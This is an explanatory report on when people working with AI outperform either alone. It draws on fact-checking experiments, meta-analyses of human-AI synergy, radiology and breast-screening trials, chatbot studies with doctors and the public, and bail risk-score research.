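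If overconfidence is the problem, neither assuring people that the AI is reliable nor exaggerating its assessments will help much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the results of a display that showed 100% for every assessment of 75% or more, and 0% for every assessment of 32% or less. A designer who expected people to take these numbers at face value would predict 74.7% accuracy. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for a display of the AI's actual assessments.

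The researchers estimate that tailoring the designs to stronger and weaker participants would also have gained little, at most half a point. Training people to doubt their own evidence might help more, but the experiment did not test this.

### A newer AI on the old curve

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026. They ran the models on 5,000 randomly chosen statements and combined the new assessments with the accuracy curve from 2024. They didn't test any new participants, so the two middle columns of results are projections.

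| AI | AI alone | People decide everything and see its assessment | Best mix | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to state a probability | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same question with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

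The researchers could not easily read Sol's word probabilities, so they asked it to state a number, and such answers are often rounded. GPT-4o lost almost six points when they questioned it the same way. The AI has therefore improved more than the first and last rows show.

With Sol and web search, people would still decide 139 of every 1,000 statements, but this would avoid only about four errors, or one for every 35 statements they checked. Most of these statements have assessments near the edge of the range left to people, where people are barely better than the AI. With GPT-4o, people would decide 455 of every 1,000 statements and avoid about 23 errors, or one for every 20 they checked.

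Requiring a person to decide everything would also reduce accuracy with Sol and web search. People who saw every assessment would be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI alone, whereas with GPT-4o they would be slightly more accurate.

Sol's accuracy is probably much higher than the measured 86.4%, because some of the database's "correct" answers are wrong. When the researchers reviewed 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, they found the database wrong or ambiguous on 12. In an earlier check of 50 random statements, they disagreed with the database on three and could not settle another three. Based on that earlier check, a perfect fact-checker would score only 88% to 94%. The samples are small, but the database may no longer be accurate enough to measure what people could add to such a model.

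Reusing the old curve is also doubtful here, because GPT-4o could not search the web and the participants could. If Sol is still at 50% on a statement after a web search, a person with Google may well be too.

But a Google DeepMind study found that people can still help an AI that searches the web. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had Prolific workers check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, and having several people check each sentence costs more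 than having one. But the gain was four times what the projection gives for Sol, so the projection may underestimate how much people can help.

### How far the results carry over

The experiment is good evidence that the method can pick a sound design from one measured curve. The specific results apply to amateurs checking Wikipedia facts with help from GPT-4o. These results include the cutoffs of 33% and 69% and the finding that showing the AI's assessment on delegated cases adds nothing.

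That last finding may depend on what the display contains. A probability near 50% gives a person almost no information, but an AI that is unsure may still have found something useful. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help on the sentences left to people. Showing the AI's search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The versions that added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not reliably improve accuracy. Most of those that combined a verdict with other information led people to follow the AI when it was wrong.

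Participants in the fact-checking experiment also had unusually good conditions for learning when to trust the AI. They knew it was calibrated and saw the right answer after every statement. In the study by Warren and colleagues, confidence labels and percentages no longer affected trust once people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right. Most people who use AI at work get no such feedback, or get it months later. The small amount of AI neglect in the fact-checking experiment may therefore be partly due to its clear instructions and constant feedback. But accuracy hardly changed over 30 or 40 statements, so feedback during the experiment can't have taught people very much.

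Longer practice may matter more. The unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' workers on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool gained experience. By then, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and a version that also showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An accuracy curve measured on beginners could therefore be out of date after a few months of work, even if the AI stayed the same.

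The statements were also easier to handle than those in much real fact-checking. They were politically neutral, most could be settled with a search, and participants had no reason to prefer one answer. Agarwal and colleagues note that people may respond differently to an AI's view of a politically charged claim.

*CANDY* (2025), a study of real Chinese misinformation, found that help from a language model improved people's fact-checking at every level of education. In one set of results, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 79.3% in the group that did worst unaided, and from 73.0% to 85.0% in the group that did best. But for the best group, web search without a language model worked just as well (85.7%). People who are good at finding evidence may need an AI's opinion much less than others do.

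## What past experiments found about AI help

When people made every decision in the fact-checking experiment, AI help produced augmentation but no synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same result on average in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 earlier experiments. Researchers use a meta-analysis to average the results of many studies and look for features that might explain why the results differ.

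### What the meta-analysis measured

The researchers searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 they found, 74 qualified. A paper had to report an original experiment with a numerical score for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together, plus enough detail to calculate how much participants' scores varied. Many experiments tested several displays or measured performance in several ways, so the 74 papers yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

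Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured the size of errors or the quality of a text. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

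On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. There was no average synergy, because people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

Compared with the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.30, with an interval that just includes zero, so the result doesn't show that they did worse than the AI. They fell short of the stricter baseline because it uses whichever partner was stronger in each comparison, which was the AI in 249 cases and the people in 121.

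The estimate of 0.64 may be somewhat too high. Smaller studies reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The comparisons with the better of the person or the AI working alone showed no such pattern.

### Which experiments showed synergy

The table gives the average result against the better of the two for different kinds of experiment.

| Kind of experiment | Comparisons | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
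|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Creation task | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Decision task | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Answer is yes or no | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) |
| Answer is one of several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) |
| AI explains its output | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| AI gives no explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
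| AI states its confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| AI states no confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

Results differed most by whether people or the AI performed better alone. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. People did better with AI help than without it in both cases, by 0.40 with a weaker AI and 0.74 with a stronger one.

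In decision tasks, people choose among set options or give a number, while in creation tasks they give an open-ended response. MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *Humans and AI* (2024), gives examples of both: diagnosing patients and spotting deepfakes are decisions, and summarizing social media posts is creation. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

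Part of that difference may again be due to whether the person or the AI was stronger. On creation tasks, the pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, so the AI was probably the weaker partner in most of them. On decision tasks, the pairs beat the AI alone by 0.22 and people alone by 0.65, which suggests the AI was the stronger partner in most of them. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed one feature at a time, so their analysis can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of a weak AI.

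Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference, and the paper suggests that researchers pay them less attention. That seems premature, at least for confidence, because the average mixes informative confidence ratings with uninformative ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For every 10 percentage points that this chance rose, the human-AI pair gained about 2 points of accuracy relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

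### Do better judges know when to trust the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on the AI. They point to the two tasks described earlier, in which the AI was 73% accurate. People judging hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

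*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment in which the "AI" was a set of prepared answers. Each participant saw 30 items. The answers were right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from two groups on which the "AI" was weak, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. Some participants also saw a warning on the weak items, for example that the model was only 20% accurate for that type.

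The published ranges imply that the 69% and 90% figures come from participants who got these warnings. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do significantly better on either task than people without AI. So the example mostly compares how well people used information about the AI's weaknesses, rather than how well they noticed those weaknesses on their own.

The results of the woodpecker task are evidence against the suspected explanation. People could tell the two species apart without help, but they did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, because they trusted those answers. Only the warning brought their accuracy back up. The results of a third task, classifying satellite images, fit the explanation better. People were right about 90% of the time alone and corrected the AI's mistakes without a warning, although the AI did not significantly raise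 their overall accuracy.

On the hotel reviews, the warnings did not help people with the weak items. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do with the warnings. But when there are only two possible answers, people can use an AI that is usually wrong by choosing the opposite of its answer. A participant who did this on the flagged reviews and followed the AI on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews.

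Arithmetic also explains some of the contrast, because the same skill at choosing whom to trust can produce synergy in one task and not in the other. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, exactly one of the two would be right in about 48 of 100 hotel reviews, and in 33 of those it would be the AI. In 100 bird pictures, exactly one would be right in about 36, and in only 14 of those would it be the AI. If people in those cases kept a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, they would score about 70% on the reviews, below the AI's 73%, and 83% on the birds, above their own 81%.

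That can't be the whole explanation, though. To reach the actual scores under the same assumption, people must have decided about 60% of these cases correctly on the reviews and 86% on the birds, so they did choose better on the birds, at least once they had the warnings.

Another test of the idea is whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed 667 people from ChatBench, the data set Kong and colleagues used, in which people answered questions alone and then with a language model. The two abilities were only moderately correlated, at 0.34, or 0.64 among participants whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. People whose prompts took more account of what information the AI had and needed did better with it, but no better alone. The study doesn't directly refute Vaccaro and colleagues,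 because it compares people within a set of tasks, whereas they compare tasks. But it suggests that a hospital can't assume its best radiologists will also be the best at using the model.

A person made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis. The arithmetic above may therefore explain much of the overall pattern, even if there was no difference in judgment.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

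People who never find out which answers were right have little chance of learning when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and recorded what participants could learn in each experiment. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice round. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answers along the way.

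The difference between experiments with and without this feedback was largest where the AI also explained itself:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explains its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help once people can check them against what turned out to be true. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This result agrees with the fact-checking experiment, which gave people feedback but no explanations.

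This evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so experiments with feedback may have done better for other reasons. The interval around the 0.30 estimate also includes zero, and the estimate comes from just 24 comparisons in four papers. One of the four is the study by Bansal and colleagues. Its people and AI were evenly matched, which left more room for synergy, and its explanations did not help on the law-school test despite the feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each feature from the 2024 meta-analysis added in turn, and the direction of the effect never changed, but only an experiment that randomizes feedback can show whether feedback caused the better results.

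Short experiments may miss improvement that comes with practice, even without feedback. In the hotel-review task, participants who got warnings became about 0.6 percentage points more accurate with each review. Their accuracy averaged 69%, but on that trend it would have reached about 78% by the end of the task, above the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact on about 25 people, so the 78% estimate is very uncertain. Still, a hospital that tests a new display for an afternoon could easily reject one that would work well after a month of use.

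Lab results obtained with instant feedback could also be too optimistic for hospitals. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

### What the average leaves out

The average effect of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workflow. About 98% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between experiments or conditions, rather than chance in who took part. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the reported spread implies that 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and that roughly two in five are positive. Similarly, the human-AI pair was more accurate than the stronger partner alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

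Hedges' g also makes effects look more comparable than they are. Suppose every participant has a true accuracy of 70%. On a test with 15 images, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 500 images, it is about 2 points. The same 5-point improvement would be a g of 0.4 on the short test and 2.4 on the long one. The meta-analysis included tests of both lengths, although the gap between their g values is narrower in practice because real participants differ in skill.

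The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge their method ignores. Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, treating the questions as a sample from all those the researchers might have asked. The synergy held up on the two tasks that involved judging product reviews, but not on the law-school test, where the pairs might not have beaten the better partner if the questions had been different. People in these experiments also did worse with the AI than without it on every question where its advice was wrong.

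The inclusion rule also affects the result because it excludes tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. An early draft of the paper included experiments that came close to such tasks, in which people with and without programming experience wrote web code with GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The researchers dropped these experiments during peer review.

A reviewer of that draft raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Hospitals and courts often keep a person involved because they fear rare, disastrous errors, which average performance doesn't capture. A human-AI pair could lose a percentage point of accuracy and still be the safer choice. The published paper does recommend that studies weigh errors by the harm they cause. But the objection only shows that keeping a person involved could help. Researchers would still have to measure whether people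 catch the disastrous errors.

Finally, many of the AI systems were simple even for their time. Experiments with "shallow" statistical models averaged −0.59, while those with deep neural networks averaged −0.02. The average also rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. These trends may overlap, since later studies could have used more neural networks. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have hoped that better AI would turn the average positive.

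### Experiments with language models

So far it hasn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers, and the results are updated as new research appears. In October 2026 the collection included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

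| | 2020 to mid-2023, mostly older kinds of AI | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern therefore holds, but the figures don't show that it has become worse, because the intervals overlap and the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Most researchers still ask only whether AI helps people, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than the total suggests.

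Using AI agents to run a meta-analysis can introduce errors, so the researchers and a model from a different company each checked samples of 30 papers at every stage. The model's decisions matched 90% of those made about abstracts and 83% of those made about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A larger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are largely missing. If current models outperform the people they work with more often, the earlier results suggest that people will gain more from AI help but find it harder to improve on what the AI does alone.

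The ChatBench results of Riedl and Weidmann seem to contradict this pattern. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with Llama-3.1-8b added 16 points and working with GPT-4o added 24. They report that, with each model, the pair did better than either the person or the model alone. But Kong and colleagues found no clear synergy with either model in the same data.

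The two papers' findings differ because the papers score the AI differently. Riedl and Weidmann use separate tests of the AI working alone, in which GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Llama 39%. Kong and colleagues count only cases where the AI gave a definite answer, in which GPT-4o was right 88% of the time and Llama 79%. Those cases may have been easier. A worker's questions may also have helped a model solve problems that it gets wrong on its own.

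Riedl and Weidmann would call that synergy, since getting a good answer from the AI is part of working with it. They also point out that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. But if a better standard prompt would get the same answers, the person adds nothing that the designer couldn't automate. A hospital that compares its radiologists with a model should therefore first get the best performance it can from the model alone. Otherwise it may credit collaboration for gains that better prompting would have produced.

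Creation tasks look less promising than they did in 2024. In the newer collection, people and generative AI performed about equally well on them. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found no significant overall difference between people's ideas and AI's. People and AI of similar ability could still do better together than either does alone, but individual scores can hide a loss of variety across the group's work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which pooled 19 studies, found that people who create with AI produce slightly more similar work.

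### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

In almost all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI both worked on the whole task. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. In one, an AI classified the images for which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the rest to a person, much like learning to defer. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone.

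In the third experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Dividing the work can fail if the weaker partner writes the first draft.

Three experiments were too few for a firm conclusion, but in the 2026 collection, experiments that divided the work also showed more augmentation and more synergy than those that didn't. Experiments that provided explanations showed larger gains over people alone, although explanations had made no difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for new experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that suit it. The randomized fact-checking experiment provides stronger evidence that dividing the work can produce synergy.

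## Trials with doctors, patients and judges

The averages in a meta-analysis don't show why AI help works in some settings and fails in others. Trials in medicine and the courts give more detail, because some researchers traced the AI's information from the system to the final decision and found where it was lost.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

In their chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, creating four conditions. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. Because radiologists differ widely in skill, the researchers compared each radiologist's own results across conditions. Most read 60 cases, 15 under each condition. A group of 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the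 AI's earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists determined the correct answers. A film counted as showing a condition if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main results held under several other definitions of a correct answer.

The AI, a research model from 2019, outperformed most of the radiologists but did not raise their average accuracy, as the first section described. 85% of the time, it gave a higher probability of a condition to a film that showed it than to one that didn't. Combining its opinion perfectly with a radiologist's would have raised this to 88%. The radiologists did use the AI's probabilities, moving their own about 18% closer to them, and they took 4% longer.

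Why they didn't improve becomes clearer when the readings are split by what the AI added to the radiologist's own view. "Error" here is the distance between her stated probability and the truth (0% or 100%).

| AI's evidence, if taken as independent of hers | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and isn't overstated | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 52% | +3.2 points |
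| Points the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel.

A radiologist can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction even if the AI's probability is sound. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a condition. She sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability. If she treated the AI's 30% as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them.

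Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI and their own reading. The weight is again the power to which a person raises the odds, so a weight of 1 means taking the evidence at face value. Radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of fact-checkers, the corresponding weights were about 0.8 and 1.6.

Both groups favored their own evidence, but for different reasons. In the earlier example, a fact-checker had odds of 4 to 1 against a statement and the AI had odds of 6 to 1 in favor. She wrongly sided with her own evidence, and giving the AI full weight would not have corrected her. A radiologist with the same odds would treat the AI's as only 1.6 to 1 and her own as 3.4 to 1. She would also answer wrongly, but giving the AI full weight would correct her.

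The example overstates the case for trusting the AI more, because it ignores the evidence that a radiologist and an AI share when they read the same film. In two versions of the model that allowed for this overlap, the AI's weight was 0.25 and 0.53. Radiologists therefore distrusted the AI in every version, though how much is uncertain. The radiologists learned about their AI from performance figures and 50 example films with its output, whereas the fact-checkers learned about theirs by seeing the right answer after every statement.

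The researchers then calculated how to divide the films for one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every film. If a missed diagnosis is very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. The most accurate division would also save about half the cost of the radiologists' time. This calculation assumes that radiologists would read just as well if they knew the AI had sorted the films.

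Still, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who gained, but knowing one's own accuracy did.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI mainly to decide how much human attention each mammogram received. In ordinary Swedish screening, two breast radiologists read every scan, and these specialists are scarce. According to Lund University, which helped fund the trial, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

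*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers found after a scan that found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Counting them is a stricter test than counting the cancers found at screening, because a program can find more cancers just by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

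The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference, which the news site ecancer describes as a 12% reduction, is roughly 82 cancers against 93 and could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, and AI-supported screening met that standard.

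The evidence on cancers caught at screening is stronger. Double reading caught 73.8% of all cancers eventually found, and AI-supported reading caught significantly more, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The published rates imply about 80% for AI-supported reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so AI-supported reading caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes earlier analyses in which AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29% and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

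Dropping the second reading halves the work on a scan, so a 44% saving means that roughly 88% of the scans had one reader instead of two. The saving didn't depend on radiologists weighing the AI's advice correctly, because the AI's score directly determined how many of them read each scan. The design also limited the harm from a wrong score. If the AI rated a scan with cancer as low-risk, one radiologist still read it.

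The higher detection rate may have come from the AI's marks, from radiologists looking harder at scans they knew were high-risk, or both. The trial tested these together, so it can't separate their effects. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so nobody knows whether the radiologists and the AI achieved synergy. The hospital can conclude that one radiologist with this AI, plus a second for the riskiest scans, did at least as well as two radiologists reading every scan.

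### Doctors with language models

Doctors working on a diagnosis can ask a language model anything, so how much it helps depends partly on what they ask. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early randomized trial of this kind of use by Goh and colleagues (2024). Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their next steps.

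The doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the same cases, the model alone scored about 90%, 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who used the model therefore gained little of its advantage. It is unclear from the scores whether they failed to ask for the better answers or saw them and rejected them. Part of the gap may also come from the grading, which gave credit for spelling out evidence on both sides. A language model does that at length, while doctors with a time limit may write down only what they need.

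GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI or when doctor and model follow a set procedure for working together. The study tested an assistant that made suggestions aloud during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still asking questions, and found some signs of over-reliance.

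Less experienced users may gain more from AI assistance. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found an improvement in students' diagnostic reasoning in a randomized trial. This fits Amin and colleagues' theoretical result that an AI adds less as a person's expertise grows.

Training that encourages doctors to use AI more will help when the AI is right and may do harm when it is wrong. To measure that harm, researchers have to include wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes such a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of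 the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and don't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Even so, they contrast sharply with the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Doctors' trust in AI seems to depend a lot on the setting. Ten correct suggestions in a row are a strong reason to trust a system, and a single category is easier to copy than a probability.

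*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals that measured the effects of both correct and wrong AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved without help. The net effect therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. A hospital will overestimate an assistant's value if it tests only cases the AI gets right, and underestimate it if the AI is wrong more often in the test than in practice, for example in three cases out of ten instead of one in fifty.

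### The public with chatbots

Patients have a harder job than doctors because they also have to know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults were asked to imagine themselves in written scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

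Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found two places where information was lost.

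| Relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, occurred as information passed from the user to the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which invited narrow replies. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

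The second loss, of at least 34 points, happened between the model's reply and the user's final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Users listed about 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. More medical knowledge in the model wouldn't fix this on its own, because the reply would also have to make clear which possibility matters most and why.

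The models were less accurate at choosing what to do, picking the best option 56.3% of the time by themselves. Participants picked it about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't.

The comparison with the model alone needs care, because no patient arrives with a case summary written by doctors. Unlike an X-ray model, which gets the film directly, a chatbot gets only what the patient thinks to mention. To replace the patient's part of the work, a system would have to ask the right questions, as a doctor does when taking a history. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, but Bean and colleagues doubt that higher exam scores alone would lead to better results for real users. Users' success rates were sometimes below 20% on topics where the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions.

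Simulated patients, played by another language model, were no substitute for the human participants either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only with simulated patients could therefore miss both losses.

### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Researchers can check a diagnosis against an expert panel, but bail decisions are harder to score, because nobody learns what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

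*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Utah for defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing, but whose judge hadn't seen the score. Within two years, police had rearrested 14.0% of those given cash bail and 9.8% of those released without it. Bail may have increased rearrests, or judges may have set it for people who were riskier to begin with, and court records can't show which.

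The earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the problem by randomizing whether the judge saw the score. These invented figures for two groups of 1,000 hearings illustrate the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, stayed out of trouble | 480 | 495 |
| Released, got into trouble | 120 | 125 |
| Cash bail, behavior without it unknown | 400 | 380 |

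Because of the random assignment, about the same number of people in each group, G, would have stayed out of trouble if released. Judges without the score set bail unnecessarily for G − 480 people, and judges with it for G − 495. Whatever G is, the score led to 15 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. It also led to five more mistaken releases, so there were ten fewer errors in total, although nobody knows either group's full error rate. The calculation works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the researchers didn't tell defendants which group they were in.

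The score in both states was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A local formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but had no clear effect on the error rate.

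One explanation is that the recommendation was worse than the judge's own decisions. In the hearings without the score, reported earlier, the recommendation would have been bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and release for 89 for whom the judge set bail. Suppose three quarters of the 195, or 146 people, stayed out of trouble. The score would then have been wrong about those 146, and the judge about the other 49. The behavior of the 89 is unknown. Even if all of them would have stayed out of trouble, which is the assumption most favorable to the score, the judge would have made 138 errors (49 + 89) in these disagreements and the score 146.

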